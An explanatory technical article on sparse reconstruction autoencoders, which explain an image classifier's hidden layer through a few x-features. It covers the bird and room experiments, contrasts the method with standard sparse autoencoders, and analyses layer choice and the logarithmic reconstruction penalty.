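# Sparse reconstruction autoencoders for explaining a neural network's hidden layer

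## What a sparse reconstruction autoencoder does

A sparse reconstruction autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers attach to one intermediate layer of a larger, trained network to explain the larger network's predictions. It compresses the thousands of numbers that the layer produces for an input into a handful (five in most of the published experiments), and a weighted sum of these is close to the larger network's prediction. People then look at what in the input drives each of these numbers and try to name it. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) developed the method for image classifiers in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, and most of the evidence about it comes from photographs of birds and rooms.

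### Explanations of the form "A because of B, C and D"

Dictionaries often explain a thing by listing a few other things, as in "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak." Qi and colleagues aimed for explanations of this kind, which are short and give reasons that are ideas at roughly the same level as the thing they explain. The inside of a neural network doesn't provide short explanations or reasons at that level.

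A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for one input are its activations. An image classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

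The classifier in the bird experiments is VGG19, a standard image network, with its weights adjusted to tell 200 species apart. Its first fully connected layer, near the output, produces 4,096 activations for each photograph. A complete account of how those activations lead to the label "goldfinch" would be exact but unreadable.

Keeping only the most useful activations doesn't work either. Qi and colleagues tried it with the Lasso, a regression method that keeps some inputs and gives the rest a weight of zero. On 30 of the bird species, weighted sums of about eight activations differed from the classifier's logits, which usually lie between 0 and 50, by an average of 3.70 on test images. Sums of 232 activations still differed by 1.03. Their own module, which uses five numbers, differed by 0.17 across all 200 species. The evidence for a species seems to be spread thinly across the layer's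 activations.

Individual activations would also make poor explanations, because many of the 4,096 respond to several parts of the bird at once. Even a short list of them would not read like "feathers, wings and a beak".

Another common way to explain an image classifier is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the regions with the most influence on the prediction. Heatmaps are easy to look at, but each one applies to a single image, and one blob over a bird's head and breast doesn't show how many separate reasons it contains. Qi and colleagues wanted reasons that hold across all the images of a category. They still used heatmaps, but drew one for each of the compressed numbers instead of the usual one for the whole prediction.

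### One photograph, step by step

The module combines two older ideas. The first is the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder turns the code into an estimate of the input. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and the input. If the code is shorter than the input, the network can't simply copy the input, so the code comes to hold the information that helps most in reconstructing it.

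The other idea is to train one network to mimic another by learning from its outputs, which requires no human labels. Engineers mostly do this to replace a slow model with a fast one. Here the small network is meant to explain the model, not replace it. It takes a hidden layer of that model as input and learns to produce the same score.

Suppose the photograph shows a European goldfinch. It passes through VGG19 exactly as it would without any explanation, since Qi and colleagues leave the classifier's weights alone. The explanation network (XNN in the original papers) picks up the 4,096 activations at the first fully connected layer. Its encoder reduces them to 800 numbers, then to 100, then to 5. Those last five are the x-features, E₁ to E₅. The explanation network multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

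estimated goldfinch logit = v₁E₁ + v₂E₂ + v₃E₃ + v₄E₄ + v₅E₅

The weights v are the same for every photograph, and only the x-features change. Each product vᵢEᵢ is the contribution of one x-feature, in the same units as the logit. The sum has no constant term, so the five contributions add up to the estimate. The estimate may differ from the classifier's own logit, and the module's output faithfulness is how closely the two match.

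Only this last step is readable. The encoder is itself a nonlinear network, with more than three million weights between the 4,096 activations and the first 800 numbers alone, and the finished explanation doesn't describe what it computes. Five x-features suffice partly because the encoder can combine all 4,096 activations in complicated ways to produce each one, whereas the Lasso can only select activations and add them up.

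The decoder maps the same five x-features back towards the 4,096 activations. Without it, the encoder could put the goldfinch logit into one x-feature and nothing useful into the other four. This would match the classifier perfectly, but the explanation would only be "goldfinch because of a high goldfinch score". A single score contains very little information about the rest of the layer, so the x-features must contain more information for the decoder to rebuild the activations.

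The network uses this layer for 200 species, so much of what the layer encodes probably has no bearing on goldfinches. If five numbers had to capture all 4,096 activations, they would hold a lot of irrelevant information. The training loss therefore lets the module rebuild some activations well and others poorly, and training determines which. This partial rebuilding is the "sparse reconstruction" in the name. A further penalty discourages x-features that duplicate one another. The decoder is not needed after training, because an explanation uses only the x-features, their weights and the heatmaps.

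### The goldfinch

For one goldfinch photograph, Qi and colleagues report that the two largest x-feature contributions are 63.1 and 15.2. From the heatmaps, a person can name the first feature "golden feather" and the second "red forehead". This comes close to the dictionary sentence that the bird is a goldfinch because of its golden feathers and, about a quarter as much, its red forehead. For a green-tailed towhee, the contributions are more even, at 37.2 for a feature they name "green feather" and 28.5 for "red crown".

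Qi and colleagues do not give the logit for the goldfinch photograph, so the contributions can't be converted into percentages of the score. The two largest contributions add up to 78.3, well above the range of 0 to 50 that the paper describes as usual for the score. Either this photograph scored unusually high, or other x-features made negative contributions that lowered the total. The two largest terms alone are not enough to tell which.

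A person has to name each x-feature from its heatmaps, because the explanation network isn't trained on words and doesn't produce them. Someone might name a heatmap that falls on the forehead "red forehead", but the same heatmap would also fit the shape of the head or the edge between red and white feathers. Tests are needed to establish whether an x-feature matches a concept, meaning something that a person recognises and can name, and whether the classifier itself depends on the red forehead. The contribution of 15.2 describes the rebuilt sum, so finding out what the original prediction depends on would require changing the forehead or the corresponding activations.

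### Where the method came from

Zhongang Qi and Li Fuxin, then both at Oregon State University, presented a first version of the method at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2017. Saeed Khorram joined them for the full paper. *Embedding deep networks into visual explanations*, the final version, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, with an improved loss function and studies with human participants, though the three researchers did most of the work between 2017 and early 2019. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, partly funded the research as part of its Explainable AI programme. The research was motivated by the kind of case the programme was meant to address, such as a doctor who must decide whether to believe a prediction of malignant cancer from a scan, knowing only the model's benchmark accuracy.

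Many methods of the time explained a classifier in terms of concepts that people had defined beforehand, such as a list of attributes or a set of captions. The Oregon State group decided against this for two reasons, which it gives in its retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021). First, people and machines may reason differently, so an explanation in human terms can mislead about what the machine does. Second, a network may be right about something for which people have no concept yet. The journal paper gives the example of early signs of cancer in medical images, where a network might find a reliable pattern before any radiologist has a word for it. Experts could then examine and check the pattern.

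There was also a technical reason. A fixed vocabulary covers only part of what a classifier uses, and Qi and colleagues point out that explanations built on one lose much of the original prediction. Five unnamed numbers can be chosen freely to fit that prediction.

One of Qi and colleagues' results on rooms gives this choice some support. They expected explanations of the category "kitchen" to include an x-feature for the stove. They did not expect one whose heatmaps fell on the lamps in picture after picture, because it had not occurred to them that lighting might help to identify a kitchen. A vocabulary drawn up in advance could easily have left lamps out. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that the features "do not always correspond to human concepts", since nothing in the training pushes an x-feature towards anything a person would recognise.

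### Not the same as a sparse autoencoder

Newcomers to the method are likely to confuse it with the sparse autoencoder, now a common tool for studying large language models. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the sparse autoencoder back to decades of work on sparse coding, which describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large set. The two methods have similar names and both use an encoder and a decoder, but they differ in nearly everything that matters for interpreting their output.

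A standard sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a layer may represent more things than it has dimensions, in which case a decomposition no wider than the layer has too few components to give each its own. The wider decomposition stays readable because only a few features are active at a time. In *Position*, a conference paper in favour of using sparse autoencoders for discovery, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition that a whole collection of texts or images spans many concepts, but a single sentence or picture contains few of them.

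In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, which introduces a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, recommends a width of 262,000 features with 30 to 60 active for most users. Sparse autoencoders are also trained on vision models, on a smaller scale. The one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 8,192 features and recovers 99.8 percent of the variance in the activations.

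In an early version of their paper, Qi and colleagues say that their autoencoder limits how many dimensions of the input it is meant to rebuild, whereas a conventional sparse autoencoder limits how many of its own features are active.

| | Sparse reconstruction autoencoder | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | A few, usually 5 | Thousands to tens of millions |
| What is sparse | The reconstruction: only some of the layer's dimensions come back well | The activity: only a few features are nonzero on any one input |
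| What the training loss contains | The model's prediction, part of the layer, and a penalty on overlapping features | Reconstruction of the whole layer, with a limit or penalty on active features |
| What the features cover | One output, such as the score for one species | Whatever the layer represents, for any output |

The prediction term makes the largest practical difference. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and this feature exists whether or not a particular answer depends on the bridge. To learn what it does, they had to change its value and watch the model's behaviour. An x-feature's contribution to one logit is known from the start, but the module does not capture anything in the layer that is unrelated to that logit.

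The contrast holds for the standard training method but not for every variant. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that some designs train on the features' effect on the model's behaviour, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists end-to-end sparse dictionary learning among the alternatives to the usual objective.

Researchers now use "SAE" for sparse autoencoder, but in the tables of Qi and colleagues it stands for stacked autoencoder, a baseline that matches the prediction and tries to rebuild the entire layer, without any sparsity. "NN" is their prediction-only baseline, which has no decoder, and "CAE" is their reconstruction-only baseline, which is trained without the prediction. Their own method appears as "SRAE". Where "SRAE" beats "SAE" in those tables, the result concerns the value of rebuilding only part of the layer and has no bearing on the sparse autoencoders of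 the 2020s.

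## Choosing the layer, the output and the number of features

Before training a sparse reconstruction autoencoder, researchers have to choose which output it should explain, which hidden layer it reads and how many x-features it may use. These choices affect one another. An output that carries little information needs few x-features, and a layer near the output makes the prediction easier to match but leaves more of the network's computation unexplained.

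### One logit at a time

Qi and colleagues restrict the method to classifiers with one or a few outputs, because a short explanation that matches the prediction is then sure to exist. A single x-feature could reproduce the goldfinch logit, so five are more than enough. With all 200 bird species in one module, such an explanation may not exist, because weighted sums of five numbers can't produce 200 logits that vary more or less independently.

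For the birds they therefore trained 200 modules, each of which explains the score of one species against all the others. In an early version of their paper, they suggest that such one-against-all explanations can "in principle" be combined into an explanation of the whole classification. Each module rebuilds one logit, and the species with the highest rebuilt logit is the prediction. But the 200 modules together have 1,000 x-features, so in practice a reader would look only at the two or three leading species. In their own check, Qi and colleagues swapped one rebuilt logit at a time into the classifier's output, so they didn't test what happens when all 200 are approximate.

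The target is the logit and not the probability, and the reason they give is "to prevent interactions with predictions on other categories." Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p by

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over all classes. The goldfinch's probability can therefore fall because the photograph also resembles another species, even if the evidence for a goldfinch is unchanged. Probabilities also flatten out near one. If golden feathers alone bring the probability to 0.999, a red forehead can add almost nothing to it, however much it adds to the logit.

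Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, had already argued for logits when they trained small networks to mimic large ones. A network that gives three classes the logits 10, 20 and 30 assigns them probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999. The logits −10, 0 and 10 give the same probabilities, so a mimic trained on probabilities can't learn that the two cases differ. In their experiments, training on logits beat both probability-based losses they tried. Rescaling each logit by its mean and standard deviation helped slightly. Anyone who does this for an explanation has to undo it afterwards to express the contributions in the logit's original units.

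### What one logit leaves out

A logit measures support for one class, but people often want to know why the classifier chose one bird species over a similar one. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, compared heatmaps computed from logits with heatmaps computed from probabilities, on the same bird dataset and with a smaller relative of VGG19. They used photographs in which the second-ranked species had a probability above 10 percent. The logit heatmaps looked much the same for the two leading species, while the probability heatmaps were almost complementary.

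They then blurred everything except the regions that a heatmap marked as favouring the second species. Before blurring, that species had 29 percent of the two species' combined probability. Its share rose to 46 percent with logit heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and to 76 percent with probability heatmaps. The regions behind a high logit are often shared by the rival species.

Explanations built from several concepts have the same problem. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) represents a class by six image crops, one per concept, and tests the explanation by stitching the crops into a single picture and classifying it. The crops for the Alaskan malamute and the Siberian husky were almost indistinguishable. The classifier labelled the malamute picture "Eskimo dog" and gave "malamute" a probability of only 0.14. Choosing crops that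 separate malamutes from huskies raised the probability to 0.50.

One remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, which keeps the advantages of using logits. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) do this for pairs of ImageNet classes in *Contrastive Concept Importance*. For beagles and English foxhounds, they found that several concepts raise both logits, so their effects partly cancel in the difference. One concept from the beagle set favoured the foxhound. Explaining the beagle logit alone would not reveal this.

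One-against-all modules are awkward for such comparisons. Subtracting the explanation of one species from that of another leaves ten terms, and both lists may contain a version of "golden feather" that a different encoder computed. Qi and colleagues used another arrangement for their studies with human participants, where one module explained four classes at once: four similar gull species in one case and four types of breast cancer cell in the other. The four logits are then weighted sums of the same x-features, and the difference between classes A and B is

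logit_A − logit_B = Σᵢ (vᵢ,A − vᵢ,B) Eᵢ

An x-feature with the same weight for both gulls cancels out, and the remaining terms are the reasons for preferring one gull to the other. For classes that people confuse, one module for a small group of them therefore seems better than one module per class, although Qi and colleagues did not compare the two.

### Which hidden layer

The module can in principle read any hidden layer. Qi and colleagues expected layers near the output to give higher-level features and an easier match, but they also had a reason to try earlier layers, which might allow more local features. Many activations in the first fully connected layer already respond to several parts of a bird, so x-features built from them are hard to confine to one part.

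VGG19 begins with 16 convolutional layers, in which each activation responds to one patch of the image. These layers form five blocks, each ending in a pooling layer that shrinks the grid of patches. Three fully connected layers follow, and the last outputs the logits. Qi and colleagues attached modules with five x-features after each block and measured the logit error, the average absolute difference between the classifier's logit and the rebuilt one.

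| Layer the module reads | Logit error, training images | Logit error, test images |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling layer 1 | 2.63 | 10.88 |
| Pooling layer 2 | 3.53 | 9.16 |
| Pooling layer 3 | 4.07 | 8.94 |
| Pooling layer 4 | 2.61 | 5.85 |
| Pooling layer 5 | 2.77 | 3.95 |
| First fully connected layer | 0.08 | 0.17 |

An average error of 10.9 is more than a fifth of the logits' usual range of 0 to 50. Even at the fifth pooling layer, the error is about 24 times the error at the next layer, the first fully connected one. Qi and colleagues conclude that a module with errors this large no longer explains the classifier.

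The early convolutional modules overfit. At the first pooling layer, the error on new photographs is four times the error on the training photographs. All the convolutional modules also fit their training photographs poorly, with errors at least 30 times those of the fully connected module.

Missing information can't be the cause, because VGG19 computes the first fully connected layer entirely from the fifth pooling layer, which must therefore contain everything the successful module uses in some form. The convolutional modules, however, have a different encoder. Its three convolutional layers use 1×1 filters, which mix the channels at each grid position but take no input from neighbouring positions. Only a fully connected layer at the end combines positions. A module on the first pooling layer has to imitate the remaining 17 of the classifier's 19 layers of weights, including most of those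 that assemble edges into shapes, with this small network. The module on the first fully connected layer has four layers of weights to imitate the classifier's last two.

The table therefore mixes the effects of the layer and the design. It is good evidence that this kind of module works at the first fully connected layer and fails at earlier layers, but weaker evidence that no compact explanation could start from a convolutional layer. A larger encoder with wider filters might match the logits better, but it would amount to a second image classifier that nobody can interpret.

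The result on handwritten digits from MNIST is similar. The classifier there has only two layers and is 98.7 percent accurate, and a module on its last pooling layer had a logit error of 1.20 on training images and 2.04 on test images. Qi and colleagues attribute the improvement over the bird results to the simpler classifier, but they don't give the range of the digit logits, so it is hard to judge how serious an error of 2.04 is. Despite these errors, the x-features were easy to read. For the digit 4, the most important one responded to two vertical lines and the next to a horizontal line in the middle, which together describe a 4 sensibly.

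Later methods also do best near the output. When Herdt and Otero Baguer took their six concepts from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet50, a newer type of image network, the network gave the stitched picture the intended label for 94.1 percent of classes, against 56.3 percent for an earlier layer. When they used crops only from images that the model had assigned to other classes, the figures fell to 71.0 and 30.0 percent. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) favours the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits, and proves that several standard ways of scoring a concept's importance are optimal there.

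*FACE* (2025), which describes another method for extracting concepts, also uses the penultimate layer and reports that earlier layers mostly represent textures and edges. It also describes a way to work at any depth by keeping the classifier's remaining layers and using them to compute the prediction. A sparse reconstruction autoencoder replaces those layers with its own encoder and a weighted sum, which is why it performs so much worse when the chosen layer is far from the output.

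However, a module attached too late has little left to explain. Each of VGG19's logits is a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations plus a constant, so matching a logit from that layer is almost trivial. A module attached to the logit itself would have no error and explain nothing. The first fully connected layer is a compromise. It leaves some nonlinear computation to summarise, but most of the computation that recognises the bird happens earlier, and the explanation shows that part only through heatmaps.

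### How many x-features

Qi and colleagues chose five x-features for each bird species after trying more. Extra x-features did not improve the results, and some ended up with a weight of zero, so they added nothing to the rebuilt logit. Qi and colleagues infer that the score for one species may not depend on many high-level visual features.

The number of x-features with nonzero weights does not show how many visual properties VGG19 uses to recognise a goldfinch. One x-feature is always enough for the prediction. The others help with the partial reconstruction, and how many of them keep a nonzero weight may depend on how strongly the training loss rewards that reconstruction. A zero weight shows that the feature was unnecessary for this module and this target.

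They also used five x-features for the room categories, without reporting a separate search, and seven for the four-class modules. If each logit is a weighted sum of x-features, four logits that vary independently require at least four x-features, so seven is three more than the minimum. Four separate modules with five x-features each would have given participants 20 heatmaps per image.

Later researchers use similar numbers for other methods. Herdt and Otero Baguer use six concepts per class, and Visser and colleagues use ten, to keep the set compact without losing concepts needed to describe the model's behaviour. All these figures reflect how much a person can take in, not a theory of how many reasons a prediction has. A module with too few x-features may merge unrelated visual properties into one, so a sensible procedure is to start at about five, add x-features until the new ones have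 weights near zero, and check the heatmaps for x-features that still mix properties.

### Learning new features or selecting neurons

An alternative is to select the most useful neurons from the hidden layer and use them unchanged. Because these neurons are already part of the classifier, this requires no encoder, which would itself need explaining. The Lasso comparison mentioned earlier tests this option. In its intermediate results, the test error on the birds falls slowly, from 3.70 with 8 neurons to 2.99 with 21, 1.84 with 68 and 1.03 with 232. An early module with five x-features, also tested on 30 random species, had an error of 0.15.

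The difference is larger on rooms, where the Lasso had an error of 4.34 with five neurons and 1.31 with 1,782. The module's error was 1.03 with only five x-features. The Lasso's errors on training and test images are similar, so overfitting does not explain its higher error.

The comparison is slightly unfair to selection because Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, which may cause some of the error with few neurons. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of combining many neurons from that of combining them nonlinearly. A linear encoder with five outputs would have helped distinguish the two.

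Selecting existing features has one clear advantage, which is that they can be switched off inside the classifier to test whether its predictions depend on them. Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2017), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, used a form of Lasso to choose between 28 and 248 features for a whole set of classes, depending on the dataset and the layers searched, and then set those features to zero. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random features. It fell furthest when the selection included fully connected layers, which suggests that the convolutional layers alone miss part of what matters. An x-feature can't be tested as directly, because it isn't a component of the classifier. The module provides a short list of features and a close match, but it makes causal faithfulness (whether the named features really produce the prediction) harder to test.

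### Architecture and training data

The bird and room modules use the same encoder as the goldfinch example, with layers of 800, 100 and n units, where n is the number of x-features. Each module is trained on hidden-layer activations and the classifier's logits for the same images. Class labels are used only to sort the images into positive examples, which show the category, and negative ones.

| | Birds, per species | Rooms, per category |
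|---|---|---|
| Positive training images | 50 | 4,000 |
| Negative training images | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive test images | 8 to 10 | about 1,000 |
| Negative test images | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The bird dataset has only about 60 photographs of each species, so negatives outnumber positives by 160 to 1. A module could reach a low average error by matching the small logits of the other species while getting the goldfinches wrong. Qi and colleagues counter this by giving positive examples more weight in training, though they don't specify how much.

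The imbalance also affects how to read the test error. If 0.17 is a plain average over the test images, as the formula suggests, about 99.5 percent of the images in that average are photographs of other birds. The classifier's logits are largest on the positive examples, the ones people most want explained, and the average could hide a much larger error on them. Anyone who trains a module should report the error on positive examples separately.

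Qi and colleagues chose the remaining settings by cross-validation, training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest. They tuned the comparison models the same way. They don't say which score they used to pick the "optimal" settings. This matters because using prediction error alone would favour a module that isn't trained to rebuild the hidden layer.

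## The training loss: matching the prediction and reconstructing part of the layer

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the weights v to minimize a single number, the loss. The terms of the loss largely determine what information the x-features contain.

### Matching the logit

Let Z be the list of activations that the hidden layer produces for an image, E(Z) the x-features that the encoder computes from them, and ŷ the classifier's logit. The first term of the loss is the average squared difference between the rebuilt logit and the real one over the M training images:

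(1/M) Σᵢ (v·E(Zᵢ) − ŷᵢ)²

Here v·E(Z) is the weighted sum v₁E₁ + … + vₙEₙ, and M is 8,050 for each bird species. Because the errors are squared, an error of 2 on one photograph adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.2 on a hundred photographs.

This term alone permits a degenerate solution, in which E₁ is the logit and all the other weights are zero. Many other useless solutions also have a loss of zero. For example, two x-features could each hold half of the logit. Or one could hold the logit plus the brightness of the sky, and another the negative of that brightness. The brightness then cancels out of the sum, but a reader would still find it among the reasons for the goldfinch prediction.

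In one example from the bird data, Qi and colleagues trained a prediction-only module with three x-features, and the first two came out nearly identical. Only one of the three was "positive", which presumably means it alone raised the score. With the full loss, a module of the same size learned three mutually orthogonal x-features.

The problem doesn't show up in the logit error. On both birds and rooms, the prediction-only baseline matched the classifier slightly better than the full method did, as one would expect, because its loss contains only the prediction term.

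### Rebuilding the whole layer

The obvious remedy is to have the decoder rebuild Z from the x-features and to add its error to the loss. For the activation with index k, let Q_k be the mean squared error over the training images:

Q_k = (1/M) Σᵢ (Z̃ₖ,ᵢ − Zₖ,ᵢ)²

where Z̃ is the decoder's estimate of Z. Full reconstruction adds the average of Q_k over all S activations to the loss, with S = 4,096 for the birds.

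The reconstruction term discourages near-duplicate x-features. Two almost identical x-features give the decoder little more information than one, so the loss falls if one of them changes to carry something new about the layer. In an early version of their paper, Qi and colleagues also hoped that if the layer's activations respond to small regions of the image, the x-features would too, because merging several regions into one number doesn't help to rebuild any of them.

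The loss now rewards information about everything in the layer, even information irrelevant to goldfinches. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) analyses a loss of the same form, a prediction error plus λ times a reconstruction error, with both computed from the same few features. When the encoder and decoder are linear, this loss has an exact solution. As λ approaches zero, the solution becomes ordinary least squares, the best linear prediction of the target. As λ grows without limit, it becomes principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, regardless of the target.

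The two goals agree only if the directions with the most variation are also the ones that matter for the prediction, which was not true of any image dataset they examined. They also trained classifiers on filtered versions of TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. Test accuracy was 45 percent when they kept only the top directions, which explain 90 percent of the variation in the pixels, and 55 percent when they kept only the bottom directions, which explain 20 percent. The mismatch was much smaller for images without a background.

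These experiments concern pixels. By the first fully connected layer, a classifier has probably discarded much of the variation that doesn't help identify birds, but kept what is needed to identify the other 199 species.

Giving reconstruction a small weight doesn't solve this. In the linear case with one logit and five x-features, matching the logit uses only one direction in the space of x-features. For any nonzero λ, however small, the other four directions capture the strongest remaining variation in the layer, which might be the colour of the plumage but might equally be the difference between sky and foliage.

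### Rebuilding part of the layer

Qi and colleagues therefore changed the form of the reconstruction term. In place of the average of Q_k, they used

(1/S) Σₖ log(1 + q·Q_k)

where log is the natural logarithm and q is a positive number chosen before training. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so an activation that the decoder already rebuilds badly can get much worse at little extra cost.

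The slope shows how strongly training works on each activation. The derivative of log(u) is 1/u, and u = 1 + q·Q_k grows by q for each unit of Q_k, so the chain rule gives

d/dQ_k log(1 + q·Q_k) = q / (1 + q·Q_k)

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss. Each step is therefore the same as for a squared error in which activation k has the weight q / (1 + q·Q_k), calculated from the current value of Q_k.

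| Error Q_k | Weight with q = 1 | Weight with q = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With q = 10, an activation with an error of 0.1 has about ten times the weight of one with an error of 2. Improving the second usually doesn't reduce the loss if it makes the first even slightly worse. The process also reinforces itself. An activation that the decoder happens to rebuild well gains weight, so more of the x-features' limited capacity goes to it, while a poorly rebuilt one loses weight as its error grows.

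Two activations are enough to show the effect. Suppose the decoder can either leave an error of 1 on both or rebuild the first perfectly and leave an error of 2 on the other. The total squared error is 2 in both cases. With q = 10, the log penalty is 2·ln 11 = 4.80 for the even split and ln 21 = 3.04 for the uneven one, so training favours the uneven one. (These are sums. The average in the loss would halve both.)

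The uneven solution still has a lower penalty even when its total squared error is much larger. The penalties are equal only when the neglected activation has a squared error of 12, because 1 + 10·12 = 121 = 11². At that point the total squared error is six times that of the even split.

Statisticians use the same function to limit the influence of outliers. *A Power Transform* (Barron, 2025) lists log(1 + ½(x/c)²) as the Cauchy or Lorentzian loss. This equals the penalty of Qi and colleagues when x is the root mean squared error and q = 1/(2c²). Errors start to count as outliers roughly at the scale c, which is about 0.22 for q = 10.

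The outliers here are whole activations, rather than individual data points as in ordinary robust regression, because the logarithm is applied to Q_k after averaging over all the training images. An activation that the decoder rebuilds well on most photographs but very badly on a few can therefore still have a large Q_k. Putting the logarithm inside the average would instead give difficult photographs less weight.

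### Comparison with an L1 penalty

The usual way to obtain sparsity is an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. Applying it to the errors Q_k would give full reconstruction again, because the errors are never negative and the penalty is therefore their sum. Qi and colleagues instead use an L1 penalty on the root error r = √Q_k for their comparison.

| Errors on two activations | Squared error | L1 penalty on r | Log penalty, q = 10 |
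|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 4.80 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 3.04 |
| 0 and 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 3.71 |
| 0 and 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 4.80 |

The L1 penalty is also lower for the uneven split, but only until the neglected error reaches 4. The penalties differ more for large errors. When r rises from 10 to 20, the L1 penalty rises by 10 and the log penalty by only 1.39. L1 would therefore keep pushing the autoencoder to reconstruct activations that five x-features cannot reconstruct.

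In the early version, Qi and colleagues also give a practical reason for choosing the log penalty, which is that it is differentiable everywhere and works smoothly with backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network. The L1 penalty is not differentiable at zero.

Qi and colleagues took the log penalty from Lee, Battle and colleagues' *Efficient sparse coding algorithms*, which lists it beside L1 as a way to make codes sparse, and applied it to the reconstruction errors instead. The penalty pushes errors towards either very small or large values, and the capacity of the x-features limits how many can be small. With five x-features for 4,096 activations, the decoder seems more likely to rebuild a few activations well and miss most of them. The errors would then not be sparse in the literal sense, which would require the decoder to rebuild most activations well.

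Signal processing research provides good evidence that logarithmic penalties encourage sparsity more strongly than L1. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, studied log(1 + |t|/ε), which has the same form as the penalty here, with t = Q_k and ε = 1/q. In one example they tried to recover a signal of 512 numbers, 130 of them nonzero, from 256 measurements. With plain L1, the largest error was 0.49. They then reweighted each entry according to the slope of the log penalty, with ε = 0.1 (q = 10). The largest error fell to 0.24 after one round, and the second round recovered the signal perfectly.

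The log penalty is not convex, so training can settle in a poor local minimum. Lee and colleagues mention this in a footnote, and Candès and colleagues found it more likely as ε shrinks. The encoder and decoder are nonlinear networks, so their training already had local minima, but the log penalty may add another kind. The random starting weights could affect which activations gain an early lead, and two training runs might then produce different x-features with similar losses. As a precaution, Candès and colleagues start from the plain L1 solution. An explanation network could similarly start with a small q and raise it gradually. Training the module several times and comparing the heatmaps would show whether the problem matters in practice.

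### The whole objective

The complete loss, which training minimises over the encoder, the decoder and v, is

(1/M) Σᵢ (v·E(Zᵢ) − ŷᵢ)² + β · (1/S) Σₖ log(1 + q·Q_k) + η · (1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{l≠m} cos²(E_l, E_m)

The last part is the pull-away term, which penalises overlap between pairs of x-features. Instead of this term, the early version of the paper has three penalties on the size of the encoder's, decoder's and predictor's weights, a standard precaution against overfitting.

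The pull-away term is needed because the other two terms do not determine the individual x-features. Suppose one module has the x-features "golden feather" and "red forehead", and another has their sum and their difference. If the last step of the encoder is linear, the second module can match the logit and rebuild the layer exactly as well as the first, because v and the decoder can undo the mixing. The exact solution of Balestriero and LeCun also determines only the space that the features span, not the individual features. But a person has to name the individual features, and few people could name a feature that is "golden feather" minus "red forehead".

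Apart from the pull-away term, the comparison models in the experiments are special cases of this loss. The prediction-only baseline sets β to zero, and the reconstruction-only baseline drops the first term. Full reconstruction is the limit as q approaches zero, because log(1 + q·Q_k) is then approximately q·Q_k, and a larger β can compensate for the factor q.

### Choosing β and q

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes the method as a trade-off between recovering the logit and rebuilding the layer, and β controls the balance. When β is close to zero, little prevents the degenerate solution. As β rises, the x-features contain more information about the layer, some of it irrelevant, and the logit error usually grows. Sparsity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The right β also depends on the scale of the logits, because the prediction term is in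 squared logit units and the reconstruction term isn't. A module for a classifier with logits between 0 and 5 would need a much smaller β than one for logits between 0 and 50.

Raising q increases the penalty on small errors, which partly works like raising β, and lowers the error at which an activation loses its influence. An activation's weight falls to half its maximum at an error of Q_k = 1/q, which is 1 for q = 1 and 0.1 for q = 10. When q is very large, the penalty in effect counts the activations that the decoder doesn't rebuild exactly, whatever the size of their errors. Candès and colleagues advise setting ε slightly below the expected size of the nonzero values. For this loss, that advice would put 1/q slightly below the typical error of the activations that the module is supposed to neglect.

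That advice depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times as large, every Q_k would be a hundred times as large, which would have the same effect on this term as multiplying q by a hundred. A value of q that works for one layer can therefore fail for another.

Differences in scale within one layer also affect how much each activation can reduce the loss. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another a standard deviation of 3, and the decoder initially outputs each one's mean. With q = 10, reconstructing the small activation perfectly lowers the summed penalty by 0.10, while halving the squared error of the large one lowers it by 0.68. The second reduction is about seven times as large, even if the classifier multiplies the small activation by a huge weight and relies on it heavily.

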